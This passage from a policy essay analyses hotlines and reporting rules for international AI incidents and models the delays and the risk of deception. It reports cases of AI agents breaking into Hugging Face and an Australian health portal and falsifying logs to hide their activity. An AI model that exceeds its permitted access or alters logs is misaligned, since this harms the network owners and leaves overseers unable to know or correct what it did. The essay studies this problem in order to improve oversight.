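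The Hugging Face break-in took place from 11 to 13 July. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

So for a week after the attack ended, the American government could not have warned anyone that an American company's agents were behind it. If the target had been a Chinese grid operator, its engineers would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders covering their tracks and, quite possibly, a trail back to the United States. Chinese officials could have used the channel to ask Washington for an explanation, and Washington could honestly have answered only that it didn't know. That answer would have sounded evasive, though it would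 still have been better than silence if an investigation followed.

When a government explains an accident, its main evidence is its software's logs. If the agents have altered those logs, the government may sincerely give a wrong explanation. Developers can reduce this risk by sending logs to a separate machine where the agents can't change them.

The gap in the Australian case was much longer. An OpenAI agent reportedly got into the health data portal in June, but notification came only in September, at least two months later. Australia is one of the United States' closest allies, so mistrust between the governments probably doesn't explain the delay. A faster line between the two capitals would have shortened it by only minutes.

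The total delay has four parts:

delay = time to notice + time for the company to report + time for the government to decide + time to send

A hotline shortens only the last of the four stages of communicating about an incident, which is delivering the message. If detection takes 60 days, reporting 10 days, the third stage two days and delivery one day, an instant hotline cuts the total from 73 days to 72. Better monitoring that halves detection time cuts the total from 73 days to 43. A duty to report within 24 hours would save another nine days.

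The United States and China each have some of the reporting rules they would need. A California law signed in 2025 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the reports go to the state, which does not conduct foreign policy. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. Those rules mainly concern damage to the operator's own network, so a developer whose agent has harmed someone else's network may not think they apply.

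### A message that does not reveal the flaw

A government could need to send a message about a defensive model in two situations. The model might misfire and affect networks abroad, for example by flooding an innocent server with traffic after misidentifying it as an attacker. Or the model's owner might discover that somebody has compromised it. The table sets out what the government could include in its message in each case and what it should hold back.

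| Part of the message | The model misfired abroad | The model is compromised at home | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Times, affected addresses and visible effects | A security system is out of service | The vendor, the model version and the input that fooled it |
| Intent | Whether a person ordered the action | The steps under way are protective | Who may approve which actions |
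| Remedy | The system is off | Services continue by other means | How the fallback works and how long it can last |
| Unknowns | Whether any data changed | Who was responsible | How investigators found the problem |
| Request | Keep records and report damage | Explain any access to the system or its suppliers | Which servers and accounts investigators are watching |

Whether a person ordered the action has become more important since the November understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. A government that reports an unapproved action by a military agent may be admitting that it failed to keep that understanding. To encourage honest reporting, both sides could agree in advance that sending an alert is not an admission of legal responsibility.

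A first message about a misfire might read:

> At 02:15 UTC today an automated defensive system on one of our networks began sending traffic to computers in your country. We stopped the system at 02:50 and are keeping it offline. A list of the affected addresses follows. No official ordered this action. The traffic probably interrupted connections. We have no evidence that it changed or copied data, but we have not finished checking. Please keep your records and tell us about any damage. We will write again by 10:00 UTC. Our duty officer can take questions now. This message is not an admission of legal responsibility.

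The recipient can check most of the message against its own records, which makes the rest easier to believe. The message also states what the sender doesn't know. If a government declares in the first hour that no data changed, then has to correct itself in the fifth, the recipient will be less likely to believe its next message.

The list of addresses and times could still reveal something about the model. If Purple's hackers were testing Green's defences at 02:14, they would learn which of their actions had triggered the system. Green could give vaguer times, but that would make its account harder for Purple to check. The list probably reveals little more, because Purple can already see the traffic on its own networks and mainly learns that Green sent it.

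The message about a compromised model is riskier, because the recipient may be the one who compromised it. If Green tells Purple that the grid's detector is unreliable, Purple learns that its access may soon disappear and that the grid is weaker than usual. Green should therefore switch to its fallback before it sends anything. Often Green will have no reason to write to Purple at all. Other users of the model need to know, but they can learn of the problem through routine disclosure.

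Green does have a reason to write if its repairs will look alarming. Suppose it cuts the grid's foreign connections and moves military bases to their own generators. Purple's analysts may read this as preparation for war, much as Soviet officers might have misread the American aircraft in 1967. Green could write:

> We are replacing a security system on a civilian network. You may see some of our networks disconnect over the next two days, and some sites change their power supply. These steps are protective, and we are taking no related military action. We would like to know whether any part of your government has had access to this network or its suppliers, and whether anything it left there could interrupt a service. Please acknowledge within one hour.

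The message doesn't identify the contractor, the three weeks or the detector, so if Purple's answer mentions the right contractor and dates, Green learns that the answer is at least partly true.

### Lies, leaks and silence

A dishonest state could misuse an alert line for AI incidents by breaking into a rival's network on purpose and then using the line to blame a runaway agent. After the events of 2026, nobody could dismiss that explanation without considering it.

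As with declared rules, Green should give most weight to the parts of a message that a liar would lose something by sending. Green's leaders put the chance that Purple was preparing an attack at 40%. On the earlier figures, they would consider striking first above 30% if they had no fallback. Suppose Purple replies with a full list of where its hackers had access, so that Green can shut them out. To use invented figures, Purple might do this 50% of the time if it was only spying and 10% of the time if it was preparing an attack. By Bayes' rule, Green's estimate then falls from 40% to about 12%, which is below the 30% threshold.

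But Purple could hand over one way in and keep another. If Purple would do this 40% of the time when preparing an attack, the same reply lowers Green's estimate only to about 35%, still above the threshold. Green should therefore check whether the list matches what its investigators already know, and keep looking after Purple says the list is complete. An excuse also becomes less useful when repeated, because a state that reports its third runaway agent in a year is either lying or unable to control its software, and its rival can ask for restrictions in either case.

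Leaks could make governments stop using the channel. Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could remain useful when tension is high, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If Purple's duty officer passes Green's alerts straight to Purple's hackers, Green will soon stop sending useful information. Purple might promise to use alerts only for safety, but Green couldn't verify this. It is safer for Green to assume that hackers will read every message, and to include only facts it can accept them learning. That excludes the details engineers would most want, so the channel will help more with explaining an incident than with repairing a model.

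A government can also ignore the call. Suppose Green's engineers have an 80% chance of reaching someone useful in Purple, its diplomats a 70% chance and its leaders a 50% chance. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 97%. They are independent when attempts fail because an official is sick or a line is broken. But when a country's leaders decide that nobody should talk, as Beijing's apparently did in 2023, all three attempts fail.

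Silence can then make matters worse than if Green had never asked. On the first set of figures, Purple fails to send the list half the time if it is only spying and 90% of the time if it is preparing an attack. If no list arrives, Green's estimate of the chance that Purple is preparing an attack rises from 40% to about 55%, even though Purple might have stayed quiet only because its officials were waiting for permission to speak.

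A crisis channel can be designed to work with slow and cautious bureaucracies. Duty officers could have standing permission to send one sentence confirming that they have received a message and saying when they will reply. If both sides know that an answer from Beijing or Washington normally takes six hours, five hours of silence is little cause for alarm. Governments can learn how long the other usually takes to reply through drills in which duty officers have to get a real answer from a ministry, which the UN's test messages do not require.

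Rivals who distrust each other still have an interest in keeping such a line open. A text on AI risks hosted by CISS, the international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also raises the concern that cyber incidents could be misread, and concludes that channels on AI safety matter even during strategic competition. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks the most realistic short-term goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Such a conversation might help Green's duty officer learn who in Purple is likely to know what Purple's hackers wanted, though it would not reveal their aims.
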